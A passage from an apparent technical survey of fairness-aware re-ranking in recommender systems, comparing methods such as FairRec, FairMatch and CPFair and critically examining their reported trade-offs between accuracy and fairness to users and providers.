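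The exchanges can be very slow. FairRec takes time of order mnK, or about 190 million steps for the Google data with lists of 20. The worst-case bound for FairRec+ adds a term of order m⁴K, and m⁴ alone is about 16 quadrillion for the same data.

### FairRec's measured losses

Biswas and colleagues scored the Google businesses in two ways, by dividing rating by distance and by using a trained model. In ordinary lists of 20, the less visible half of the businesses got 32% of all positions under the first method and 5% under the second. On Last.fm, the less visible half of the artists got 11%.

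FairRec made exposure much more even on all three sets of scores and, according to Biswas and colleagues, caused only a very small loss for users. They measured the loss by how much of the ordinary list's total preference score each user kept. With α = 0.5 and the distance-based scores, users kept an average of 98.34% under FairRec and 98.41% under FairRec+. FairRec+ also reduced envy, but such small gains hardly justify its running time.

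The 98% figure comes from the most favourable case, where scores are based on distance. Users in different places then prefer different businesses, so even the ordinary lists spread exposure fairly widely.

Popular providers lose more exposure. To measure the losses, Biswas and colleagues calculated the proportion of exposure each provider lost compared with ordinary lists, counting gains as zero, and took the average. With α = 1, the average loss was up to 20%. They also tested guaranteeing a larger minimum exposure to businesses with higher ratings, and FairRec met all of these guarantees.

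The FairRec paper does not compare its method with an exact solver. It rejects integer programming because that would need an envy constraint for every pair of users, about 125 million for the Google data. Its closest baseline is the iterative method from *Multistakeholder recommendation with provider constraints*, stopped after 100 steps. Without the envy limit, however, enforcing a minimum for each item is a network-flow problem. Solving it exactly would show how much of FairRec's loss comes from the minimum and how much from taking turns.

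### FairMatch: finding relevant items that few people see

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, take a different route. Their method, FairMatch, uses maximum flow to find items worth promoting. Each user starts with 50 candidates, and a pipe connects each candidate to the user. The pipe's capacity is

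$$w_{iu}=\lambda\,\text{rank}_{iu}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{visibility}_i.$$

The rank is 1 for the user's best match, and visibility is the number of candidate lists that include the item, rescaled to the same range as the ranks. Low capacity therefore means that the item suits the user and appears in few candidate lists. A second version instead uses the combined visibility of all the supplier's items.

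FairMatch sends the same amount of flow into every item and calculates how much can reach the users. Some items cannot pass on all their flow because they have few connections to users or because those connections have low capacity. FairMatch selects these items for promotion, removes them from the network, recalculates the capacities and repeats the process until it finds no more. It then replaces the most frequently recommended items in each user's original top ten with promoted ones. The operator sets the maximum fraction of the list that FairMatch may replace.

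The flow calculation is exact, but it maximises neither the lists' total score nor their fairness. FairMatch is therefore a heuristic and does not guarantee any supplier a minimum level of exposure.

The table gives results for the supplier version and for Antikacioglu and Ravi's network-flow method. Each cell lists precision first, then the Gini index of supplier exposure, which is zero when exposure is equal.

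| Data and base model | Original lists | FairMatch | Network flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, matrix factorisation | 0.097, 0.686 | 0.095, 0.617 | 0.096, 0.649 |
| Last.fm, neural network | 0.080, 0.661 | 0.071, 0.535 | 0.079, 0.624 |
| Last.fm, nearest neighbour | 0.080, 0.813 | 0.073, 0.659 | 0.077, 0.781 |
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 0.332, 0.845 | 0.311, 0.779 | 0.314, 0.791 |
| MovieLens, neural network | 0.312, 0.848 | 0.292, 0.777 | 0.298, 0.797 |
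| MovieLens, nearest neighbour | 0.190, 0.896 | 0.206, 0.871 | 0.190, 0.885 |

FairMatch made supplier exposure more even than network flow did in every row, but its precision was lower in five of the six. Mansoury and colleagues tried to compare settings with similar losses of precision, but the losses were not always similar, as the second row shows. Network flow also balanced exposure across items rather than suppliers. With the neural network on MovieLens, a simpler greedy method that rewards lists for including long-tail items beat FairMatch on both measures, with precision of 0.310 and a Gini index of 0.752.

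### A minimum within each list

An operator can avoid linking users' lists by giving a group enough exposure in every list. *Recommendations with minimum exposure guarantees* (Lopes, Alves and colleagues, 2024) uses an integer program that maximises expected preference while giving a group of items a minimum share of exposure. In *Making Recommendations Fairer*, Alves (2025) adds that the program can instead require a protected group's exposure to be at least a chosen multiple of another group's.

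Exposure in this program depends on rank. In a list of ten, a minimum of 40% of the total exposure comes to 1.82. A group can meet this minimum with items in first, second and tenth place, or with items in the last six places.

Alves puts the number of unknowns at no more than K times the number of items, compared with the square of the number of items in earlier programs. For lists of ten and a catalogue of 5,000 items, that is at most 50,000 unknowns instead of 25 million. The count does not grow with the number of users, which implies that the program builds one list at a time. It can therefore serve users as they arrive, and no user's list depends on earlier users.

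Lopes and colleagues report a small cost in accuracy. Active users often lost none, which Alves attributes to their existing interest in long-tail items.

### Exchanges between users and population-based search

Local search starts from complete lists and makes small changes that improve them. In the three-user example, FairRec with the order 1, 2, 3 gives B to user 2 and D to user 3. If the two users swap these items, every item still appears the same number of times, and the total score rises from 4.2 to the optimum of 4.5. FairRec+ requires everyone involved in a swap to gain, so it would not make this one, in which user 2 loses 0.1. When exposure depends on rank, a swap leaves the items' exposure unchanged only if both have the same rank in their lists.

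*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* contains a related procedure, Oracle2Fair. It starts with the most accurate lists that the relevance labels allow. It then replaces the item that appears in the most lists with an item that has not yet appeared in any, changing one user's list at a time. If possible, it chooses a user for whom the new item is relevant, and among those users it picks the one whose list ranks the overexposed item lowest. After each replacement, it moves the user's relevant items to the top of the list and records accuracy and fairness. It stops when no item appears more than once or when every item has appeared in a list.

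The recorded scores trace a path from the most accurate lists to very fair ones. Researchers can judge real re-rankers against this path. Oracle2Fair can't run in a live shop because it needs to know what users will choose. It also never reverses a replacement, so there may be better compromises between accuracy and fairness than the ones it finds.

Population-based methods, such as genetic algorithms, keep many complete solutions at once. They combine parts of the better ones, make random changes and repeat. These methods could suit fair re-ranking because a population can hold many compromises between accuracy and fairness, but well-documented examples appear to be rare. One likely obstacle is that each solution contains every user's list, so combining two solutions can easily break the exposure rules.

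### Speed, guarantees and the order of users

In the table, m is the number of users, n is the number of items, and V and E are the numbers of junctions and pipes in FairMatch's network.

| Method | Worst-case time | Guarantee to providers | Guarantee to users | Depends on order of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFROM, offline | Kmn + Km log m | none | none | yes |
| TFROM, online | Kn per request | none | none | yes |
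| FairRec | mnK | ℓ places for all but at most K items | envy limited to one item | yes |
| FairRec+ | m⁴K + mnK | intended to match FairRec | intended to match FairRec | yes |
| FairMatch | below V³E | none | none | no |
| Lopes and colleagues | depends on solver | minimum for a group in each list | none | no |

*TFROM* itself gives a much higher bound for the offline version, of order Knm² log m, which multiplies the time for sorting users by the time for going through their candidates. The procedure sorts users once for each place in the list and then goes through their candidates, so the two times should be added.

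Drawing a new random order for each mailing would at least stop the same users from always going first. FairRec is also fast enough that the operator can try many orders and keep the lists with the highest total score. In the three-user example, a random order reaches the optimum one time in three. A shop that answers requests as they come cannot use either method, because its customers determine the order.

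## What does fairness between groups of users cost in accuracy?

In the best-known experiment that limited the gap between active and inactive users, the gap shrank and average accuracy rose. One later test of the same method also found an average gain, but another found that accuracy fell by about half. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what information the re-ranker had about users' later choices and in how many users belonged to the better-served group.

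### A smaller gap and higher accuracy

Li and colleagues tested their 2021 integer program on Amazon purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products, with between 14,681 and 38,609 users per dataset. They trained four base models: the matrix factorisation models BiasedMF and PMF, the neural network NeuMF, and STAMP, which uses the order of purchases. Each model scored a user's held-out purchases together with 100 random items the user had never bought, and the integer program chose ten of these items. The "active" group was the top 5% of users by number of purchases, total spending, or the price of their most expensive purchase.

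The table gives F1@10, in percent, for NeuMF on the grocery data before and after re-ranking.

| Active users chosen by | Active users | Everyone else | All users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 36.02 → 20.81 | 12.51 → 14.99 | 14.51 → 15.48 | 23.51 → 5.82 |
| Total spending | 33.16 → 17.34 | 12.82 → 15.32 | 14.51 → 15.49 | 20.34 → 2.02 |
| Highest price paid | 22.84 → 15.76 | 13.98 → 14.76 | 14.51 → 14.82 | 8.86 → 1.00 |

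The other models gave similar results. With users grouped by number of purchases, overall F1 rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Overall NDCG rose in all twelve. F1 for active users fell by between 27% and 44%.

Overall accuracy can rise despite such losses because inactive users are the large majority. Let p be the share of users in the better-served group, L the average accuracy they lose, and G the average accuracy that everyone else gains. Overall accuracy changes by (1 − p)G − pL, so it rises when

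$$\frac{G}{L}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The averages in the table's first row imply that active users made up about 8.5% of the users tested, probably because they were more likely to have a purchase in the test set. To keep overall F1 unchanged, the other users therefore had to gain only 0.09 points for each point active users lost, and they gained 0.16. With STAMP on the health data, they gained almost exactly 0.09, and overall F1 stayed at 13.15%.

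This explains why a gain for inactive users counts for so much, but not where the gain came from. The program had the same preference scores as the base model, and the original lists were already the best possible by those scores. The program needed other information to find items that inactive users were more likely to buy.

### What relevance labels let the program do

The method needs relevance labels during re-ranking, but Li and colleagues do not say which purchases the program counted as correct.

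The published results strongly suggest that it used the test purchases themselves. Of the 36 gaps in F1 that Li and colleagues report after re-ranking, 23 are an exact number of tenths of a percentage point, such as 5.00 or 1.90. Chance would produce about four. A solver that maximises preference tends to stop just inside the limit, so this pattern makes sense if the researchers chose round limits and the solver checked them against the labels used in the test. If it had checked them against separate validation purchases, the test gaps would have scattered around the limits. (The paper says that ε was half of the original gap, but many of the reported gaps are far smaller than that.)

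Suppose an inactive user has one held-out purchase, which the base model ranks 11th with a score of 0.51, while the tenth item scores 0.52. A program with the label can swap the two items, which lowers the preference score by 0.01 and raises the user's F1 from 0 to 0.18. Without the label, only a slightly higher score distinguishes this item from the other 90 outside the list.

The program can also use labels to identify which items to remove from an active user's list to lower that user's F1. The active group is so small that changing one active user's F1 moves the gap about eleven times as much as the same change for an inactive user. This strongly favors removing correct items from active users' lists, and the program adds correct items to inactive users' lists only where doing so lowers preference very little.

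The rise in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about live use. If each inactive user had one held-out purchase, an F1 of 12.51% would mean that 69% of them had it in their top ten, and 14.99% would mean 82%. A program with access to the labels that optimized only for accuracy could raise that share to 100%, since every held-out purchase was among the candidates. The experiment shows that lists with a smaller gap and higher overall accuracy existed, but not that a shop could find them before its customers made their purchases.

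The 100 random items made the task even easier. An item ranked about 800th among all 8,713 groceries would have a roughly even chance of reaching the top ten when ranked against 100 random items, but no ordinary candidate list would include it.

Li and colleagues also varied the limit for NeuMF on the grocery data. The lists became more accurate overall as the limit got stricter. This is surprising for a restriction on an optimisation problem, but easy to explain if each tightening forces the program to use more of the labels.

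### Re-testing the method without the labels

Rahmani and Dehghan repeated the experiment with estimated relevance instead of the labels. They used eight datasets, covering films, books, music, shopping, product reviews and places to visit. Their six base models ranged from neural networks to a rule that recommends the most popular items. They grouped users in two ways, by activity and by how many popular items each user had chosen. Combining the datasets, models and groupings gave 96 cases. The program limited the gap in NDCG between groups of users.

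On average, the gap shrank by 41.73% and overall NDCG rose by 4.446%. Larger reductions in the gap tended to accompany larger gains in NDCG, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.60 for the two groupings. This is better evidence than the original experiment because a live shop would also have access to the estimates.

The average improvement in the gap is hard to interpret, however, because it gives tiny gaps the same weight as large ones. On Last.fm, the most-popular rule had a gap of only 0.0024 between active and inactive users. Re-ranking reduced it to 0.0009, which counts as an improvement of 62.5%.

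It is also unclear how the program improved inactive users' lists. When Rahmani and Dehghan grouped users by activity on Epinions, a set of product reviews, inactive users' NDCG rose with all six base models. With NeuMF, for example, it rose from 0.0429 to 0.0485. If the program had estimated accuracy only from the base model's scores, no swap could have raised an inactive user's estimated accuracy. The program could have narrowed the estimated gap only by making active users' lists worse, and it would have left inactive users' lists unchanged. The estimates must therefore have contained other information. Rahmani and Dehghan mention the training data as well as the model's predictions but give no formula, so it is difficult to judge whether another operator could expect the same gains.

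When Last.fm users were grouped by activity, re-ranking did not change the results for three of the six models. For two of these, inactive users already had the better lists. The third, a neural network called VAECF, had an NDCG of 0.0651 for active users and 0.0556 for inactive users. Its results probably stayed the same because the gap was absent from the estimates or too small there to exceed the limit.

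The gap shrank most on datasets with many interactions per user and per item, such as MovieLens and Gowalla, and least on the two Amazon datasets, which had the fewest. The original experiment used only online shopping data, so its large reductions in the gap are probably due in large part to the labels.

### The choice of groups

Li and colleagues chose active users in three ways, which produced very different gaps from the same lists. The gap was 23.51 points when they chose by number of purchases and 8.86 points when they chose by highest price paid. They suggest that one expensive purchase is a poor sign of how active someone is over time.

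The choice of user groups also affects how well re-ranking appears to work. For NeuMF on Epinions, re-ranking shrank the gap by 86% when Rahmani and Dehghan compared the most active 5% of users to the rest, but by only 19% when they compared the 20% of users with the most popular items in their histories to the rest. On Last.fm, grouping by activity showed little or no unfairness for most models, while grouping by popular items showed a clear gap for all six.

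The size of the better-served group can even decide whether overall accuracy rises or falls. VAECF on Epinions is a good example, because the original lists were the same for both groupings:

| Better-served group | NDCG, better-served | NDCG, everyone else | NDCG, all users | Gain per point lost | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 5% | 0.0801 → 0.0488 | 0.0425 → 0.0459 | 0.0444 → 0.0461 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
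| Top 20% by popular items | 0.0601 → 0.0500 | 0.0405 → 0.0420 | 0.0444 → 0.0436 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Other users gained more for each point the better-served group lost when that group was 20% of users than when it was smaller. Overall accuracy still fell, because four times as many people lost accuracy. On Last.fm, re-ranking with users grouped by popular items lowered overall NDCG for five of the six models. Any claim that fairness between users improves accuracy should therefore include the group sizes.

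Rahmani and Dehghan conclude that a fixed cut-off, such as the top 5%, does not transfer well between kinds of data. They suggest grouping users by several features at once, perhaps with a clustering algorithm. Clustering would find similar users, but someone would still have to explain why a gap between two clusters is unfair. That is easier when the groups are men and women or older and younger people, whom the law often protects.

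### When both groups lose

*Practical perspectives of consumer fairness in recommendation* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2023) compared several fairness methods on data that record users' gender and age. The results for the integer program are in a team member's doctoral thesis, *Unfairness Assessment, Explanation and Mitigation in Machine Learning Models for Personalization* (Medda, 2024). The MovieLens data had 6,040 users, 72% of them men, and the Last.fm data had 268 users, 58% of them men. A positive gap in the table means that men's lists were more accurate than women's.

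| Data and base model | NDCG, all users | Gender gap in NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, BiasedMF | 0.112 → 0.051 | 0.017 → 0.001 |
| MovieLens, NeuMF | 0.117 → 0.057 | 0.016 → −0.001 |
| MovieLens, PMF | 0.119 → 0.056 | 0.013 → −0.002 |
| MovieLens, STAMP | 0.022 → 0.020 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| Last.fm, BiasedMF | 0.287 → 0.114 | −0.095 → −0.060 |
| Last.fm, NeuMF | 0.250 → 0.138 | −0.073 → −0.026 |
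| Last.fm, PMF | 0.200 → 0.071 | −0.062 → −0.027 |
| Last.fm, STAMP | 0.160 → 0.113 | −0.021 → 0.002 |

The gap on MovieLens almost vanished for three of the models, but so did half of the accuracy. Combining the overall averages with the shares of men and women gives the result for each group. With BiasedMF, men's NDCG fell from about 0.117 to 0.051, and women's from about 0.100 to 0.050. The re-ranker made recommendations much worse for the very group that it was supposed to help. (Medda also writes that fairness methods generally made no substantial difference to NDCG on MovieLens, but that cannot apply to the integer program, whose loss of NDCG the thesis elsewhere calls very high.)

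A shrinking gap can also be misleading when everyone's accuracy falls. With BiasedMF on Last.fm, re-ranking reduced the gap from 0.095 to 0.060, but overall NDCG fell by a larger proportion. The gap therefore grew from 33% of the average to 53%, leaving men further behind in relative terms.

Accuracy is harder to preserve here than in the 2021 experiment because the better-served group on MovieLens is the majority. To keep overall accuracy unchanged, women would have to gain about 2.5 points for each point that men lost. But the group sizes cannot explain why women's lists got worse. If the program had access to the test labels and found the optimum, there would have been no reason to remove correct items from women's lists, since that lowers the preference score and widens the gap. The program either measured the gap in some other way or found a solution that was far from optimal.

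Longer candidate lists may have added to the harm. Medda notes that the solver stored a variable for every predicted user-item pair, whereas the original method considered only the top items. With longer lists, the program could make many more changes, and errors in its estimate of the gap could do more damage.

Medda also checked the gap in F1, the measure Li and colleagues had used, and found that the gap did not shrink consistently for any of the models. On MovieLens, BiasedMF went from an advantage of 0.003 for men to an equally large advantage for women. A re-ranker can therefore appear fair by NDCG while only reversing the gap in F1.

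### Equalising explanations or categories

Recommendations can differ between groups of users in more than accuracy. *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs* (Fu, Xian and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that explain their recommendations. These systems use a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts that connects users, products, brands and product features. They recommend an item by finding a path to it from the user, and the path serves as the explanation. For example, a system might suggest a sweater because the user has already bought something from the same brand.

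Fu and colleagues compared the most active 5% of users with the rest in four Amazon datasets and found that the less active users received less accurate recommendations and had less varied paths. They measured variety with Simpson's index of diversity, a measure from ecology based on the chance that two randomly chosen paths follow the same pattern, such as "same brand as an earlier purchase". For a user with ten paths, that chance is 100% if all ten follow one pattern and 44% if five follow one pattern and five follow another.

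They then re-ranked the recommendations with an integer program that accounted for both accuracy and variety. They report better recommendations and smaller gaps between the groups. They also argue that the difference in paths is a major cause of the difference in accuracy, but this is harder to establish. Someone with few purchases has fewer starting points for paths and also gives the model less to learn from, so a lack of purchases could cause both differences. Adding variety to the explanations would then do little for accuracy.

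Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Bias vs Bias*, look at the categories of items that different groups see. In MovieLens, men's histories contain more action films and women's contain more romances, and a base model can exaggerate the difference. Their re-ranker compares the categories in a user's list with the average history of people who do not share that user's gender, age group or occupation. It chooses the list I that maximises

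$$(1-\beta)\sum_{v\in I}s(u,v)\;-\;\beta\sum_c o(c)\log\frac{o(c)}{r(c)}.$$

Here s(u,v) is the preference score, r(c) is the share of category c in the list, and o(c) is its average share in the histories of the other groups. The last sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. The operator sets β between 0 and 1. A greedy method builds the list.

Suppose men's histories are 60% action and 40% romance, while women's are the reverse. If rank is ignored, a woman's list has the following penalty before multiplying by β:

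| Action films in ten | Romances in ten | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |

The penalty disappears only when her list looks like the average man's history. Men's lists are pulled just as strongly towards women's histories, so a very high β would reverse the difference between the groups instead of removing it. A moderate β can balance this pull against the preference scores and bring both groups close to five of each. This is much less of a problem for an attribute with many small groups, such as occupation, because the average of everyone outside a small group is close to the average of all users.

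Kheya and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy on three datasets. Their method does not need relevance labels, which makes it much easier to use in a live system than a limit on the user gap, but it does need each user's gender, age or occupation. It is also designed for a different kind of fairness, under which a woman who simply likes romances may see fewer of them without getting better service in return. The method is easier to justify when the categories are job vacancies or news.

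### The levelling-down objection

A limit on the gap between user groups can be met equally well by a loss for the better-served group or a gain for the worse-served one. Critics of equality as a goal call the first case levelling down, and argue that it is hard to see what has improved if some people lose and nobody gains. The MovieLens results are worse than the usual example because both groups lost.

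The main reply from Li and colleagues is that inactive users gained more in total than active users lost. That would be a good answer if the gains carried over to live use, but they probably depended on the labels. Any operator can make an active user's list worse by replacing the best matches with poor ones, but improving an inactive user's list requires information about that user that the base model didn't capture. Without that information, making active users' lists worse may be the only way to meet the fairness limit.

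Another reply is that an operator need not aim for equality. Li and colleagues call the excessive pursuit of fairness unnecessary, and Fu and colleagues say they do not seek absolute parity because users' preferences and histories differ. A looser limit reduces the harm to active users, but the program still favors the same swaps, and when the active group is small, these often make active users' lists worse.

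Equal F1 is also a questionable target, because F1 depends on how many purchases each user has held out. Many active grocery shoppers must have had several, since their average F1 before re-ranking was 36.02%, which is impossible with a list of ten and one held-out purchase. Suppose an active user has five held-out purchases and an inactive user has one. For both to have an average F1 of 15%, the lists must contain 82% of the inactive user's purchases but only 22% of the active user's. When Li and colleagues set the limit ε to zero for NeuMF on the grocery data, the two groups' F1 became almost equal, but active users' NDCG, another reasonable measure, fell below everyone else's.

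Narrowing an accuracy gap between groups for its own sake is easiest to defend when users compete. If active job seekers see the best vacancies first, they may take jobs that others would have wanted, so giving them a worse list could leave more chances for everyone else. Shoppers rarely compete for groceries or films in this way. Ekstrand (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives Strategies for RecSys*, argues more generally that the remedy should depend on the application, its users and the aim. A shop that wants to serve inactive customers better could directly try to raise their accuracy without letting the active group's average fall. The program would then at least leave the lists alone when it could not improve them.

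## What does fairness to providers cost, and who pays?

Every place a re-ranker gives to a small provider comes from another provider, and the user who sees the new item may like it less. Both losses vary widely between experiments. In one of the best-known results, long-tail items more than doubled their share of the lists while NDCG fell by 2.5%. Later tests of the same method on larger datasets found losses of 7% to 21%.

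### The CPFair experiments

Naghiaei and colleagues tested their re-ranker, CPFair, on eight datasets covering films, music, books, places to visit, product reviews and shopping, each with between 943 and 2,677 users. The four main base models were two kinds of matrix factorisation, PF and WMF, and two neural networks, NeuMF and VAECF. For each of the 32 combinations of dataset and model, they compared the original lists with lists re-ranked for fairness to users only, to providers only and to both, which makes 128 cases.

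In these tests, CPFair's user penalty compared the NDCG of the most active 5% of users with everyone else's. Its provider penalty compared the share of places held by the most popular 20% of items with the share held by long-tail items. The researchers tuned the weights separately for each dataset and model to balance fairness and overall NDCG.

The table gives their detailed results for two datasets. The long-tail shares are for re-ranking on both sides, but re-ranking for providers alone produced almost the same shares.

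| Data and base model | Long-tail share of places | NDCG, original | NDCG, users only | NDCG, providers only | NDCG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, PF | 17.2% → 38.9% | 0.0321 | 0.0337 | 0.0304 | 0.0313 |
| Epinions, WMF | 5.8% → 6.8% | 0.0235 | 0.0236 | 0.0234 | 0.0234 |
| Epinions, NeuMF | 0.9% → 1.5% | 0.0447 | 0.0456 | 0.0448 | 0.0455 |
| Epinions, VAECF | 8.1% → 10.6% | 0.0444 | 0.0443 | 0.0438 | 0.0439 |
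| Gowalla, PF | 29.7% → 51.2% | 0.0592 | 0.0662 | 0.0570 | 0.0618 |
| Gowalla, WMF | 42.3% → 53.0% | 0.0338 | 0.0357 | 0.0318 | 0.0334 |
| Gowalla, NeuMF | 7.6% → 11.3% | 0.0563 | 0.0585 | 0.0552 | 0.0583 |
| Gowalla, VAECF | 28.9% → 30.8% | 0.0608 | 0.0623 | 0.0600 | 0.0619 |

The last column understates how much the provider penalty lowers accuracy. In seven of the eight rows, the user penalty alone raised NDCG, so the two-sided result combines that gain with the loss from the provider penalty. With PF on Epinions, re-ranking for both sides lowered NDCG by 2.5%, while re-ranking for providers alone lowered it by 5.3%. An operator already using the user penalty would lower NDCG by 7.1% by adding the provider penalty. Over all 32 combinations, average accuracy fell from 0.2832 to 0.2756 with re-ranking for providers alone, and rose to 0.2868 with both penalties.

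### Why some lists hardly changed

With NeuMF on Epinions, the long-tail share rose only from 0.9% to 1.5%, possibly because the gaps between scores were too large. With a weight of 0.05, CPFair's adjustment lets a long-tail item replace a popular one only if its score is less than 0.10 lower. For example, if the last popular item in a list scores 0.42 and the best long-tail candidate scores 0.36, the candidate replaces it, but if the scores are 0.95 and 0.60, the popular item stays.

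The candidate lists may also have contained few long-tail items. NeuMF's original lists included only 252 of the catalogue's 2,060 items, while PF's included 1,045. Two-sided re-ranking added eight items for NeuMF and 56 for PF.

The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. Tuning may also have picked a small weight for NeuMF because a larger one would have reduced accuracy too much. An operator with the same problem could start by counting the long-tail candidates. If there are plenty, a larger weight will work, but it will reduce accuracy.

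Re-ranking can substantially change NeuMF's results. In *Fairness for All*, Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo (2023) used a re-ranker of the same kind with a weight of 0.1 on data from Foursquare, a service for finding places to visit. Popular and long-tail items ended up with equal exposure, but NDCG fell by 23%, from 0.0083 to 0.0064.

### Going past parity

CPFair's signed penalty can push the lists past equal exposure, as it did with WMF on Gowalla. Popular items had 15.5 percentage points more of the places than long-tail items before two-sided re-ranking and 5.9 points fewer afterwards, which Naghiaei and colleagues report as a deviation of −0.059.

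The paper's combined fairness score keeps the signs of the user and item gaps, so an advantage for long-tail items cancels out part of the disadvantage for inactive users without helping those users. By this score, two-sided re-ranking with WMF on Gowalla improved fairness by 62%. If the absolute values of the gaps are used instead, the improvement is about 40%.

The lists favoured long-tail items if the target is parity between groups, but not if it is parity between items. Even after the overshoot, the average popular item appeared 3.6 times as often as the average long-tail item. For an operator who wants equal exposure per item, the re-ranker stopped far too early.

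### Which users bear the loss

With PF on Epinions, re-ranking only for providers lowered inactive users' NDCG by 6%, from 0.0298 to 0.0280, while active users' NDCG rose slightly. The same thing happened with PF on Gowalla. Naghiaei and colleagues suggest that, in some domains, active users choose a mix of popular and less popular items while inactive users mainly want the popular ones. If so, a bonus for long-tail items will suit active users better. With WMF on Gowalla, however, NDCG fell for both groups, and by a slightly larger percentage for active users.

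Naghiaei and colleagues conclude that re-ranking only for providers tends to harm fairness to users more than re-ranking only for users harms fairness to providers. They measure the user gap as the difference between active and inactive users' NDCG divided by the sum. Averaged over the four base models, re-ranking for providers widened this gap from 0.380 to 0.388 on Epinions and from 0.221 to 0.227 on Gowalla. Re-ranking for users slightly narrowed the exposure gap on both datasets. They explain that changes to active users' lists barely affect total exposure because active users are only 5% of all users.

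These effects are small, and the averages over all eight datasets do not clearly support the conclusion. The paper calls a change in the user gap from 0.3280 to 0.3234 a worsening, but a smaller gap is an improvement. The safer conclusion is that when re-ranking for providers reduces accuracy, some of the loss can fall on inactive users, so an operator should check accuracy for both active and inactive users.

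### Higher costs with real brands and brewers

CPFair's original tests used item popularity to stand in for providers. Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, tested CPFair with 20-item lists on three datasets that record each item's brand or brewer and have more than 10,000 users each. A lower Gini index means more equal exposure among providers.

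| Data and base model | NDCG | Change | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products, BPRMF | 0.1000 → 0.0932 | −7% | 0.726 → 0.643 |
| Amazon beauty products, LightGCN | 0.1254 → 0.1111 | −11% | 0.710 → 0.653 |
| Amazon beauty products, SGL | 0.1639 → 0.1344 | −18% | 0.697 → 0.656 |
| Amazon films and TV, BPRMF | 0.1137 → 0.0944 | −17% | 0.773 → 0.647 |
| RateBeer, BPRMF | 0.4952 → 0.3909 | −21% | 0.942 → 0.873 |

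On the beauty data, CPFair reduced accuracy more and improved equality less when the base model was more accurate. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. A more accurate model's original ranking matches users' preferences better, so changing it loses more accuracy.

The set-up may explain part of the larger loss. Li and Hong chose settings mainly by the Gini index, which probably favoured stronger re-ranking than the original tests did. CPFair balances popular and long-tail items, while the Gini index compares providers, and a single brand may sell both kinds of item. CPFair was also a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. Even so, these results make it hard to treat a loss of 2% or 3% as typical.

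### Losers within a favoured group

A long-tail group that covers 80% of the catalogue includes moderately popular items as well as items that almost nobody has chosen. Pellegrini and colleagues asked whether re-ranking for the whole group harms its least popular members. They reproduced the provider side of CPFair on five datasets with five base models.

Pellegrini and colleagues measured an item's novelty as $-\log_2 p$, where p is its popularity, and scaled the results from 0 to 1. They then averaged the novelty of the recommended items in the popular group and in the long-tail group. Re-ranking the recommendations of MultiVAE, a neural network, on Amazon luxury beauty products halved the gap in exposure between the groups. Average novelty fell from 0.72 to 0.16 in the popular group and from 0.76 to 0.43 in the long-tail group. They conclude that the re-ranker seriously harms the least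 popular items in both groups.

These numbers are weaker evidence of harm in the long-tail group than they appear to be. The fairness term depends only on how many places each group gets, so it cannot change the order of two long-tail items in a user's list. If the list gains long-tail places, the best solution keeps every long-tail item already there, however obscure, and adds the next highest-scored ones. Average novelty can therefore fall because better-known items join the list, without any obscure item losing a place. The harm is more likely to be real in the popular group, which loses places. Its lowest-scored items are dropped, and these are often its less popular members.

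Pellegrini and colleagues' remedy multiplies each preference score by the item's novelty raised to a power γ. They tested light, medium and heavy versions, with γ at 0.1, 0.33 and 1. The table shows the results for MultiVAE on Foursquare. A group-fairness score of 1 means exposure matches the target exactly.

| Lists | NDCG | Fairness, 50:50 target | Fairness, 20:80 target | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
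| Original | 0.0111 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Re-ranked for groups | 0.0097 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Light novelty bonus | 0.0095 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Medium novelty bonus | 0.0056 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Heavy novelty bonus | 0.0027 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Here, raising novelty above its original level reduced accuracy by three quarters. Pellegrini and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal or absent, which fits some of the light versions but not this result. Their overall score gives equal weight to accuracy, group fairness and novelty, so large gains in fairness and novelty can offset a steep drop in accuracy.

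Small differences in accuracy mean little in these tests because the base models rarely found a relevant item. On the luxury beauty data, ordinary group re-ranking lowered MultiVAE's accuracy by 7%, from 0.00934 to 0.00869. With 2,719 users, that drop is equivalent to fewer than two users' lists going from a perfect score to zero.

A more direct way to look for losers is to split the total inequality in exposure into a part between groups and a part within them. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2026, using a family of measures from welfare economics called the generalised entropy index. One member of the family is

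$$T=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} s_j\ln s_j,$$

where M is the number of providers and $s_j$ is provider j's relative exposure, meaning the average exposure of its items divided by the mean of these averages over all providers. To find the part between groups, replace each provider's exposure with the mean of its group and calculate T again. The rest of the inequality lies within groups.

Suppose two large providers have an exposure of 4 each and two small ones have 2 each. T is 0.06, all of it from inequality between the groups. A re-ranker changes the exposures to 3 and 3 for the large providers, and 6 and 0 for the small ones. The groups now have equal means, so the result is perfectly fair by a group measure. But T has risen to 0.35, all of it from inequality within the small group, where one provider gets no exposure.

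Other members of the family put more weight on neglected providers or on dominant ones, so the choice of measure can change which lists look fairer. For example, exposures of 40, 40, 40 and 0 are more unequal than exposures of 66, 18, 18 and 18 by T (0.29 against 0.20), but less unequal by the version that gives more weight to dominant providers (0.17 against 0.24). Li and colleagues found several such reversals between real methods on three datasets. An operator should therefore decide whether neglect or dominance is the greater concern before comparing re-rankers.

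### When the recommended product is a bundle

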